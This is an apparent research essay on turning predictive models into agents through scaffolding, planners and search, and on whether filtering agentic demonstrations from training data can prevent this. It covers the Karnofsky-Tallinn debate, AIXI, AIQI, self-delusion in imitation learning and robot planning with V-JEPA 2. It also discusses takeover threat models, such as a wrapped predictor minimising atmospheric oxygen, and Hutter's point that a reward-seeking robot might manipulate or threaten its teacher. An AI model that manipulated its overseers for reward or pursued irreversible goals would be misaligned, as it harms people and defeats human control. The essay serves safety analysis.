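# Turning predictive models into agents with scaffolding and search, and what this means for filtering training data

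## What does it mean to turn a predictor into an agent?

A predictive model estimates what comes next, such as the next word of a document or the next frame of a video. An agent chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to have. A short program can turn a predictive model into an agent. The program describes several possible actions to the model, one at a time, and collects a forecast of each result. It then carries out the action with the best predicted result and starts over. People concerned about AI safety have debated this construction since at least 2011, years before language models were good enough to make it worth trying.

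A developer might delete records of people and machines pursuing goals from the training data, in the hope that the model won't learn to pursue goals itself and will be safer. Even then, if outside code can supply the goal and choose the actions, anyone with the model and some programming skill could turn it into an agent.

### Predictors

Language models start out as predictors. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) gives the standard quantity that training pushes down:

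$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the token that actually came next. That token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The formula has no term for what happens in the world after someone reads the output.

This stage produces a base model. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Models can also be trained to predict video and sensor readings. Researchers use the term "world model" for a model that predicts how an environment will change.

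### Agents

The term "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition, according to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which catalogues such systems. It is often defined by what a system does. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent as a system that makes plans, works through tasks with several uncertain steps and interacts with its environment, with little or no human oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a loop as the deciding feature, so a system must be able to act, take in the outcome and adapt its strategy to count as an agent.

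*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more exact test, which is whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The test rests on the idea that an agent picks an action because it expects the action to bring about an outcome it wants. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it fails the test.

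Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left wins it with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. If the odds on the cheese are swapped and the mouse learns this, it goes left.

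Both of those numbers are predictions. A predictor could produce them without having cheese as a goal, and one line of code could then choose an action by picking the larger number. That code is a planner, an algorithm that compares possible actions by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. Together, the predictor and planner also pass the test, provided the predictor receives the information about the cheese, because the planner's choice changes when the predictions change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that some systems people readily call agents fail the test. A thermostat fails because it would keep running the heater in the same way after someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. Most policies (rules for choosing actions) produced by reinforcement learning fail because they stop adapting when training stops. Kenton and colleagues count these systems as agents only together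 with the processes that made them.

A planner can be one part of a scaffold, which is the ordinary code that writes a model's prompts, runs the actions the model chooses, stores the results and calls the model again. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes prediction as a search through hypotheses about the world and planning as a search through policies.

### Agentic demonstrations, and the idea of leaving them out

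An agentic demonstration is training data that records someone or something pursuing a goal through a sequence of actions. The clearest examples are logs of AI agents at work. *TrajLong* (2026) calls such a log a "trajectory" and defines it as an ordered record of messages, agent actions and the observations that tools return.

Developers now train models on large numbers of trajectories. The data for *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) included 39.4 billion tokens of them. In an early snapshot of 859,176 trajectories, about 17% contained a single assistant turn, while about 14,000 had more than a hundred turns. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* describes a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses roughly 200 billion tokens of agent data and reasoning text, with the same next-token objective as pretraining. A model can therefore pick up an agent's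 habits just by learning to predict the agent's next move. Looser examples of trajectories are much older than AI, such as the written record of a chess game or a forum thread in which someone works through a boiler repair.

Data filtering means removing chosen material from the training data before the model trains on it. In Anthropic's version, an automatic scorer rates every document for harmfulness, and the developer drops those that score above a threshold. Moving the threshold trades some usefulness for safety. Filtering is attractive because it acts early. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that safeguards added later leave the unwanted capability inside the base model, where attackers can bring it back with clever prompts or fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studies open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify,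 reports that existing post-training methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. In introducing that work, the research group EleutherAI explains that a model that lacks the knowledge to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses a request.

These filters remove text on dangerous topics. To prevent agency the same way, a developer would have to remove examples of goals being pursued, in the hope that a model that has never seen this behavior will not pursue goals itself. It is not obvious that this would work as well as removing recipes for explosives, because a few lines of code might well supply a missing goal even though they cannot supply a missing recipe.

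### Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011

That possibility came up in an exchange that began on 10 May 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell spoke by telephone with Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn was a programmer and a supporter of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky doubted that the institute's work would turn out to matter. He said that if one could design a computer to calculate what the world will look like after different possible actions, one could design it to report this information and leave the acting to people. The idea took shape over about two weeks as they continued by email (transcript in Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

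Tallinn had his answer by 13 May. A question-answering machine of that power would be an unstable arrangement, because somebody, knowingly or through a bug, might connect a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal to it. He imagined a master that repeatedly queries the machine for the best packets to send to the internet in order to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky wrote back the same day with the program he had been picturing, which ran to two lines:

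```
$prediction = prediction_function($data, $hypothetical_action);
print $prediction;
```

A predictor that takes a proposed action as input, as this one does, is now called an action-conditioned world model. Karnofsky agreed that such a predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he worried that a human would use it to take over the world. On 15 May Tallinn restated his point that connecting the master would create a "powerful optimizer", which could start rewriting itself or change the future in some other irreversible way. Karnofsky compared his program to Google Maps, which plans a route but does not drive the car unless the owner connects it to the car. He thought no reasonable person would find that easy or tempting.

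Three days later he sent a longer sketch. It goes through every possible action, runs the prediction function on each, scores the predicted outcome with a utility function (a formula for how good an outcome is by the user's lights) and keeps whichever action is in the lead. Then it reports the winner. This is already a planner. Tallinn's master, written out in the same style, needs a different ending and a loop:

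```
repeat:
    for each possible action:
        outcome = predict(data, action)
        score   = utility(outcome)
    execute the action with the highest score   # Karnofsky's version reports it
    add what happened to the data
```

On 25 May Tallinn asked whether adding such a main loop would be "rather trivial". Karnofsky answered "probably though not definitely", because a program that can only send packets of data might not accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human. By late June they were arguing about likelihoods, and Tallinn gave a less than 10% chance that the first general AI would take the form Karnofsky described, have no side effects, and never be used to build another kind of AI.

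### Tools, agents and Yudkowsky's reply

The following year, Karnofsky (2012) developed his side of the correspondence into a distinction between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then displays the calculation to a user, while an agent executes the action. Programmers can choose to build a tool wherever they can separate the two steps, which Karnofsky believed is possible in nearly all modern software.

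Karnofsky offered this as reassurance, but programmers can swap the endings in either direction, and one of his own examples ran both ways. IBM's Watson could list its candidate answers with their scores, or go into an "agent mode", as it did on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Karnofsky also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, and he answered that security measures should stop them. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues on economic grounds that people will build agents.

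Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute responded with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, part of which supports the view that conversion is easy. He expected that a planning machine that only gives advice and one that acts would look far more alike on the inside than on the outside. He also denied that software normally only gives advice, since computers reallocate memory without a user's approval and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

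Yudkowsky's argument also casts doubt on the word "trivial". Karnofsky's sketch loops over all possible actions, which no planner can do for a hard problem. Google Maps, for example, does not check every route. Yudkowsky would have built it on a standard search method that uses estimates of the remaining distance to decide which routes to examine, and the faster variants of that method no longer guarantee the best route. His best example is the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can predict exactly where a given sequence of turns leads. Even so, he says researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer.

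Yudkowsky listed four components of Karnofsky's design that nobody had explained: an understanding of what the user wants, a world model, a planner that doesn't have to try every option, and a function that explains the chosen plan to the user. Tallinn's master doesn't need the first or the last, because its goal is a measurable quantity and it doesn't explain its plans to anyone. It still needs the world model and the planner, and most of the evidence on turning predictors into agents concerns one or the other.

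In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong judged a tool only slightly safer than an agent if the person using it cannot evaluate its plans. The best plan from a very capable machine might be "type this sequence of commands", and the person would then have to trust the machine's summary of the commands.

A predictor may also be an agent before anyone adds scaffolding. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) acknowledges that a machine that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who act on its answers. Genewein and colleagues go further and call such a machine an agent whose actions are texts. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) resist this view. They distinguish making forecasts to influence events from forecasting what agents do and what actions cause, and their "Scientist AI" proposal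 keeps any agency in code outside the predictor.

### The argument in premises

With the terms in place, the case against relying on filtering is short:

1. A good predictor can forecast what follows from each of the actions available.
2. Simple code can rank those forecasts against a goal, execute the best action and repeat.
3. The combination chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects, so it is an agent.
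4. Therefore, withholding agentic demonstrations from the training data does not prevent agents.

The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that a predictor can become good in the sense of premise 1 without training on the demonstrations. Premise 3 is easy to satisfy. One line of code with the mouse's two numbers is enough, but nobody worries about that agent, because safety depends on how capable the combined system is.

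The argument could fail if the predictor doesn't learn what effects actions have. A model trained on records of people carrying umbrellas on wet days learns that umbrellas go with rain, but not whether opening an umbrella causes rain. Genewein and colleagues list as an open question when, in practice, third-party experience is enough for learning to plan and act. Filtering might make this problem worse, because a trajectory records both what the agent did and how the world responded, and a developer who deletes the log loses both.

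The wrapper may also work poorly. Karnofsky's doubt about data packets and Yudkowsky's point about search were both of this kind. If a wrapped predictor is only a weak agent, the argument shows only that filtering fails to prevent weak agents.

Or a developer may filter training data to get a predictor with no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues warn that models trained to predict human text may learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, even if no designer specified them. If someone else could still attach a goal to the predictor from outside, that would not show that the filter had not worked for this purpose.

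## How does planning turn predictions into actions?

Tallinn's master program scores each action by its predicted outcome and executes the best one. That works when the reward comes immediately, but many goals take several actions to reach. In chess, the reward may come only at the end of the game, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) notes that an agent maximising only its next reward would play very badly. A planner for such goals has to predict how the world will respond to each of its actions over a sequence of steps.

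### Expectimax

The standard way to look ahead is expectimax, which averages over whatever the agent does not control and maximises over what it does:

$$V(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{x}P(x\mid h,a)\,\big[\,r(x)+V(hax)\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is an action, and $x$ is something the agent might perceive after taking it. The predictor supplies $P(x\mid h,a)$, the probability of $x$ given that history and action. The reward in $x$ is $r(x)$, and $hax$ is the history with the new action and perception added. $V(h)$, the value of the history, is the most reward the agent can expect from there on. Because calculating $V(h)$ requires $V(hax)$, the planner starts from the last move, after which no further reward is counted, and works backwards. The number of moves it looks ahead is its horizon.

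Suppose an agent has two moves left. Action L earns 1 point with probability 0.6 and leaves the agent in the same state. Action R earns 0 points but leads to a new state, where any action earns 2 points with probability 0.8. In the original state, the best last move is L, which earns 0.6 points on average. In the new state, any last move earns an average of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points. Starting with L is therefore worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 points and starting with R is worth 0 + 1.6 = 1.6, so the planner picks R. If it looked only one move ahead, it would pick L.

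Changing one line of the planner can make it count every point as a loss. On the last move in the original state, R is now the better action because it yields no points. Starting with L is worth −0.6 + 0 = −0.6 and starting with R is worth 0 − 1.6 = −1.6, so the planner picks L. The predictor and its forecasts are unchanged, so the preference lies entirely in the wrapper, the code around the predictor.

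### AIXI

Expectimax needs a predictor, and in the example the probabilities came for free. Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment and has unlimited computing power. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives it in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

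- $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- $a_k$ is the action in cycle $k$. The environment answers it with an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, which is a number.
- $\arg\max$ selects the action that makes everything to its right as large as possible.
- $q$ is a program that might be generating the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.
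- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. $U(q,a_1..a_m)$ is what $q$ outputs when it receives the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$.

The last sum is the prediction part. It runs over every program that reproduces all the observations and rewards so far and then continues with the imagined future. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program that is one bit shorter counts twice as much. Ray Solomonoff developed this method of prediction in the 1960s. After the sequence 01010101, a program that keeps printing 01 gets more weight than one that prints 01 four times and then switches to zeros, because it is shorter. A program drops out of the sum once it disagrees with what the agent has seen.

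This method learns quickly when measured by the number of observations rather than computing time. For a source of random bits that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total expected squared error over an endless sequence is at most about 350, plus a constant. Solomonoff's predictor took only observations as input, but Hutter added actions and found that the predictions still converge on the truth by the same reasoning.

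Everything to the left of that sum is expectimax planning, written out in full. The maximisations and sums alternate because the agent sees $o_k$ and $r_k$ before it chooses its next action, so its choice can depend on them.

Good predictions do not guarantee good behaviour, even for AIXI. The convergence result covers the actions the agent takes, but not actions it never tries. Hutter also shows that no agent can earn as high a long-run average reward in every possible environment as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

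### An approximation that runs

No computer can run AIXI, because its sum over programs is incomputable. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) built the first practical approximation by replacing both halves of AIXI with methods that need less computation, and they ran it on a workstation.

Their predictor turns the history into bits and forecasts each new bit from the bits just before it. If the context 01 has come up three times, followed twice by a 1 and once by a 0, the predictor gives a 1 the probability (2 + ½) / (3 + 1) = 0.625. It is hard to decide how far back to look, because short contexts may leave out something important and long ones rarely recur. Context tree weighting avoids this choice by averaging over every way of making it, up to a maximum depth $D$, with more weight on simpler ways. Computing this average directly takes time on the order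 of $2^{2^D}$, but a recursive shortcut makes the time proportional to $D$.

Veness and colleagues adapted the method so that the predictor receives each action as context but is not trained to predict actions. The predictor therefore learns what follows an action but not which action an agent would take, whereas language models trained on trajectories learn both.

The planner is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. Full expectimax would be hopeless on the largest test, a version of Pac-Man with 4 actions and 65,536 possible observations. Looking four moves ahead there means considering about 5 × 10²¹ sequences, even before counting the different rewards. The search builds a tree of possible histories by repeating four steps until time runs out:

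1. Starting from the present, follow the tree downwards, choosing actions by a rule that balances promising ones against neglected ones.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new branch.
3. From there, choose actions at random until the horizon, while the predictor makes up the world's responses.
4. Add the total reward to the running average of every branch along the path.

The rule in step 1 picks the action with the highest

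$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

where $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward from earlier simulations that took action $a$ after history $h$. Dividing by $m(\beta-\alpha)$, the horizon times the range of possible rewards, puts it on a common scale. $T$ counts visits, so the second term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried, and $C$ sets the size of the bonus. As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge on the expectimax values. (The same kind of search can also run over pieces of text.)

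### The games and the scores

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems. In Tiger, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the correct door with probability 0.85. Finding the gold earns 10 points, and finding the tiger loses 100. In Extended Tiger, the agent must sit to hear the tiger and stand up before opening a door, and the gold is worth 30 points. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it. In Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards, the opponent plays a game-theoretically optimal strategy.

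The table shows the average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles, and the experience and computing time the agent needed to play near-optimally. The last column shows results with a simpler planner instead of tree search. This planner tries each first action, then acts at random, and picks the first action with the best average reward.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Search time per move | Score with tree search | Score with simpler planner |
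|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

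In most of these games the simpler planner does about as well, so an accurate predictor accounts for most of the performance. Extended Tiger is the exception because the agent has to listen, stand up and then open the correct door. The simpler planner scores −0.97 in that game, close to what an agent would get by listening forever.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) reports that an agent using an earlier version of the predictor reached optimal play in every test game with a known optimum. In rock-paper-scissors this took a million cycles, whereas in published results a rival algorithm, Active-LZ, still fell short after 100 million. The tic-tac-toe result is modest, because the opponent moved at random and the agent's main difficulty was learning to avoid illegal moves, which lost the game at once.

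Pac-Man was much harder, with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states and no known optimal strategy. The agent had to cross a 17 × 17 maze without seeing the map. It could sense the walls around it, ghosts and food in its line of sight, and the smell of nearby food. It gained 10 points for eating a pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for meeting a ghost. Veness and colleagues found that the score rose both with more experience and with more simulations per move. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which lets it eat them, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

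The agent started without the rules of any of these games or demonstrations of how to play them. Its predictor learned from the agent's own actions and the observations and rewards that followed. In Pac-Man, almost every early move was random, and after 100,000 cycles the agent still moved at random about 37% of the time. As random moves became rarer, more of the data came from the planner's own attempts to score points, but the planner didn't need such data to get started.

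This is good evidence that planning can produce goal-directed behaviour without demonstrations to copy. It is weaker evidence about filtered language models, because the agent could test its actions and see the results, and its training data included the reward it was trying to maximise. A model trained only on text about other people's actions has neither advantage.

### Predicting the reward directly

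An agent can also choose actions without a model of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that predicts returns rather than simulating futures. A return is the total reward over some number of future moves, with later rewards counting for less. For each available action, AIQI forecasts the return if it takes that action now and then acts as it usually does. It picks the action with the highest forecast, except for occasional random moves.

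Returns are awkward to learn from because they arrive late. If a return covers twelve moves, the agent cannot calculate the return on its latest move until eleven more have passed. Kim and Lee get around this by using several predictors in rotation, each trained only on completed returns.

Given suitable settings, AIQI provably comes as close to optimal behaviour as one likes, eventually. The proof assumes that the correct return-predictor is among the candidates the agent starts with. This requirement is strange because the correct predictor depends on the agent's behaviour, which in turn depends on the predictor it uses. There is a known solution, but it uses an idealised device called a reflective oracle.

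Kim and Lee also built a working version of AIQI with the same context-tree method as Monte Carlo AIXI and compared the two on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Across eight runs of each, AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time in all three games, because it did not have to search before every move. Monte Carlo AIXI got only 40 simulations per move on the grid, compared with 500 in its original experiments, and Kim and Lee note that it can still reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. AIQI's advantage here is therefore speed, and it might not win with unlimited time.

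AIQI can choose badly when its data come from another player. Kim and Lee construct a game in which an unbroken run of correct moves earns a reward of 1, a correct start followed by a mistake earns 0, and a wrong start earns a small reward, say 0.3. Suppose the player often starts correctly but completes the run after only 15% of those starts. A return-predictor trained on this data learns that a correct start has an average return of 0.15 and a wrong one 0.3, so AIQI starts wrong. Expectimax with an accurate model of the same game would find the full run and its reward of 1, even though the player rarely completed it.

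It is also harder to give AIQI a new goal, because its forecasts depend on the old one. In the two-step example, a return-predictor trained on a point-seeking agent predicts a return of 1.2 for L, since that agent would choose L again. Flipping the sign gives −1.2, but an agent avoiding points could switch to R on the second move and lose only 0.6. Tallinn's argument is strongest for predictors that forecast events while separate code does the scoring.

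### Cost and reward

AIXI is defined as if computation were unlimited. Hutter describes a version that considers only programs up to $l$ bits long and runs each for at most $t$ steps, which takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps in total. Even at $l = 100$, $2^l$ is about 10³⁰. The context tree is practical to run because it can express so little. In Pac-Man its basic context was 96 bits, which covers fewer than four moves. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

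The equation also takes the reward as given. The reward arrives from the environment with each observation, and the mathematics does not specify who sends it or why. Hutter expected humans to supply it so that they could dictate what counts as good. Nine years later he imagined a robot whose reward combined its battery level and physical condition with marks from a teacher. One possible consequence he listed was that the robot might manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. He thought the robot would probably not tamper with its own reward system, since that could lead to its death and leave it with little reward in the long run.

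A model trained on ordinary text or video has no reward channel, so anyone who wraps it in a planner has to write code that scores the predicted outcomes, as Karnofsky's utility function did. Counting points in a game takes one line of code, but scoring a forecast of how a company will look in five years is much harder. The planner will choose actions that do well on whatever the code measures.

### Why planners favour overrated actions

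A predictor that is right on average can still mislead a planner, because the planner chooses the action with the highest forecast, and that forecast may be high because of an error.

A planner that picks the action with the highest forecast can do worse when it considers more options, unless the predictor is accurate enough to tell them apart. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the predictor forecasts its value exactly. The other actions are worth 0, and their forecasts have independent random errors that follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With one worthless alternative, the planner chooses wrongly 16% of the time. With ten, it chooses wrongly 82% of the time. With a thousand, it practically always chooses wrongly, and the highest forecast averages about 3.2 for an action worth 0.

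More simulations solve only part of this problem. In Monte Carlo tree search, an action may look good after a few lucky samples, but the search keeps sampling actions that look good, and further samples bring its average down. However, the average converges on the action's value according to the predictor. If the predictor overrates the action, a longer search will just select it more reliably.

Looking further ahead adds more chances for error. Veness and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total squared error in the agent's estimates of value, for environments that their context trees can represent. The limit grows with the cube of the planning horizon, so looking twice as far ahead makes it eight times as large, though actual errors may be much smaller.

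An agent that keeps learning can correct some of these mistakes. When it tries an overrated action, the reward is lower than predicted and the predictor adjusts. But it may never discover that it has underrated an action, because it has no reason to try it. This is one reason Veness and colleagues forced their agent to make random moves. Their argument that the agent approaches the best possible long-run reward applies only to environments where it can recover from any mistake. Tallinn's example, in which a program removes oxygen from the atmosphere, does not meet that condition.

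A predictor that finished training before a planner was added can't correct itself this way unless the wrapper feeds the results back to it. If it was trained only on others' behavior, it may also treat its own actions as evidence about the world, which would distort the forecasts the planner compares.

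## Can a model that has only watched be used to plan?

A planner has to predict what will happen if the agent takes an action. A model trained on recordings has learned what happened after other people took that action, which can be quite different.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference with a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize worth +1 and the other a frog worth −1, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. Experts know where the prize is, so they always open the right box. A model trains on records of which box the experts opened and what they found, but the records don't include what the experts knew.

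When the model sees an expert open a box, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty. The experts opened each box equally often, so when the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random. It again predicts a prize with certainty, because every expert in its records found one, but the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about where the prize is.

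This mistake would also mislead a planner. Suppose the agent can look inside a box before opening one, by giving up 0.1 of reward. Looking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while opening a box without looking is worth 0 on average. A predictor that makes this mistake forecasts a reward of 1 for opening either box without looking, so the planner never looks first.

In symbols, let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box someone opens and $o$ what is inside. The forecast after watching an expert is

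$$P(o\mid a)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid a)\,P(o\mid \theta,a)$$

and the correct forecast for the model's own action is

$$P(o\mid do(a))=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,P(o\mid \theta,a)$$

The notation $do(a)$ means that the agent sets the action, which statisticians call an intervention. Only the first factor inside the sum differs. An expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there, so $P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=1$. If the model opens box 1 without information about where the prize is, $P(\theta=1)$ is still one half.

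### The remedy, and when nobody needs it

Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own past actions as interventions. The model can then learn from the effects of its actions without treating the actions themselves as evidence.

They illustrate this with five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the play as an intervention, the probability that machine 3 is the best falls from 20% to about 8%. If it treats the play as an expert's choice, the probability rises to 33%, because an expert would seldom play machine 3 unless it was the best. In three simulated runs of 20 plays, the uncorrected model settled on the wrong machine twice. In one of those runs, it played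 the same bad machine 19 times and won five times. The corrected model found the best machine by the end of each of its three runs.

The problem disappears if no unrecorded fact (a hidden common cause) influenced both the action and the result. If the records showed where the prize was, observing and intervening would give the same forecast. Ortega and colleagues add that the error should be small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. A camera pointed at a cup and a robot's gripper shows most of what the person steering the robot could see, while a doctor's written prescriptions leave out much more of what the doctor knew.

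Random actions also avoid the problem, because no hidden factor can influence both a random move and its result. Veness and colleagues' game-playing agent began with random moves. Experts choose their actions using what they know, which may include things that the model can't see and that also affect the result. Expert demonstrations can therefore be worse than random actions for teaching a model what actions do.

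The remedy is hard to apply to a fixed set of recordings. If an expert is available during training, the model can act, see the result and then learn what the expert would have done. But a recording doesn't show what would have happened if the model had chosen differently from the expert. Splicing in another recording that begins with the model's choice doesn't help, because the prize may have been in the other box when that recording was made. Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem that more data alone would not solve. Solving it requires assumptions about what the hidden causes might be.

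### V-JEPA 2: a million hours of watching and 62 hours of actions

Most video has no record of actions. A clip may show a hand closing around a cup, but it doesn't include the commands that moved the hand. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *V-JEPA 2* by training a model in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers hid patches of each clip in more than a million hours of internet video and trained the model to predict what was missing. The model predicted a representation, a set of numbers summarising the content of the image, rather than the pixels themselves. It could therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every blade of grass. This stage produced an encoder that turns images into representations.

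In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from DROID, a public dataset of robot-arm recordings. Each action was seven numbers describing changes in the position, orientation and gripper opening of the robot's hand. Given the current image, the state of the arm and an action, the predictor forecasts the representation of the image a quarter of a second later. They trained it without information about what task the arm was performing or whether the attempt succeeded. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

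To make the robot do something, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The program then runs this loop:

1. Encode the photograph and the current camera image.
2. Sample several hundred candidate action sequences from bell curves.
3. Predict where each sequence leads, and score it by how far the predicted representation is from that of the photograph.
4. Fit the bell curves to the best candidates and sample again, repeating this about ten times.
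5. Execute the first action of the resulting plan, take a new image and return to step 1.

The score in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{E}(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\,s,z)-z_g\rVert_1$$

where $s$ is the state of the arm, $z$ and $z_g$ are the representations of the current image and the goal, and $P$ is the predictor. Lower is better. Engineers call the whole loop model predictive control. Because the robot looks again after every action, it can recover from some bad forecasts. The program is close to Tallinn's master program, with a photograph as the goal.

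Assran and colleagues tested the planner on robot arms in two labs that do not appear in DROID, with ten trials of each task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations, and Cosmos, a video generator. Octo's developers had trained it on more than a million robot recordings, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on all of DROID. They also trained Cosmos further on DROID and used it for planning in the second lab.

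| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | 60% | – |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | 70% | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
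| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action on one graphics card, comparing 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. Cosmos took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, so moving one object took over an hour.

The planner beat an imitator trained on far more robot data, but people did some of its planning. In the comparison with Cosmos, it planned only one action ahead. For picking up and placing an object, the researchers gave it three photographs in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well, because the predictor has to infer from the image which direction each command will move the arm.

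### Planning from a single photograph

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) did not use the intermediate photographs. Its predictors have up to 8 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for V-JEPA 2-AC, and were trained on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot. Given one photograph of the final state, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% to lift one and 27% to pick one up and place it elsewhere. Planning still took several seconds per decision, even with multiple graphics cards.

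π0.5, an imitation-trained model that follows written instructions, had almost the opposite results, scoring 5% on grasping, 0% on lifting and 53% on picking and placing. Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly because they had different training and different kinds of goals. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because DROID consists mostly of picking and placing and rarely includes verbs such as "lift". A planner that uses a photograph as its goal doesn't depend on how often people demonstrated the task.

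Whether such a model can be used to plan depends on how well it predicts. In simulation, none of the models Zholus and colleagues trained could push an object towards a target until training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations. Reaching around an obstacle improved reliably with scale only after they trained the models to predict ten steps in a row, instead of two, from their own output. Even then, the smaller models tended to leave the arm stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle.

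The predictor's design also affects how well planning works. The predictor in *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene as separate objects, reached 86.1% success across four kinds of robot-arm task, compared with 35.2% for a newer version of V-JEPA 2. The 15-million-parameter model in *LeWorldModel* (2026) plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained models, with competitive results on a range of control tasks.

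### Predictors that expect success

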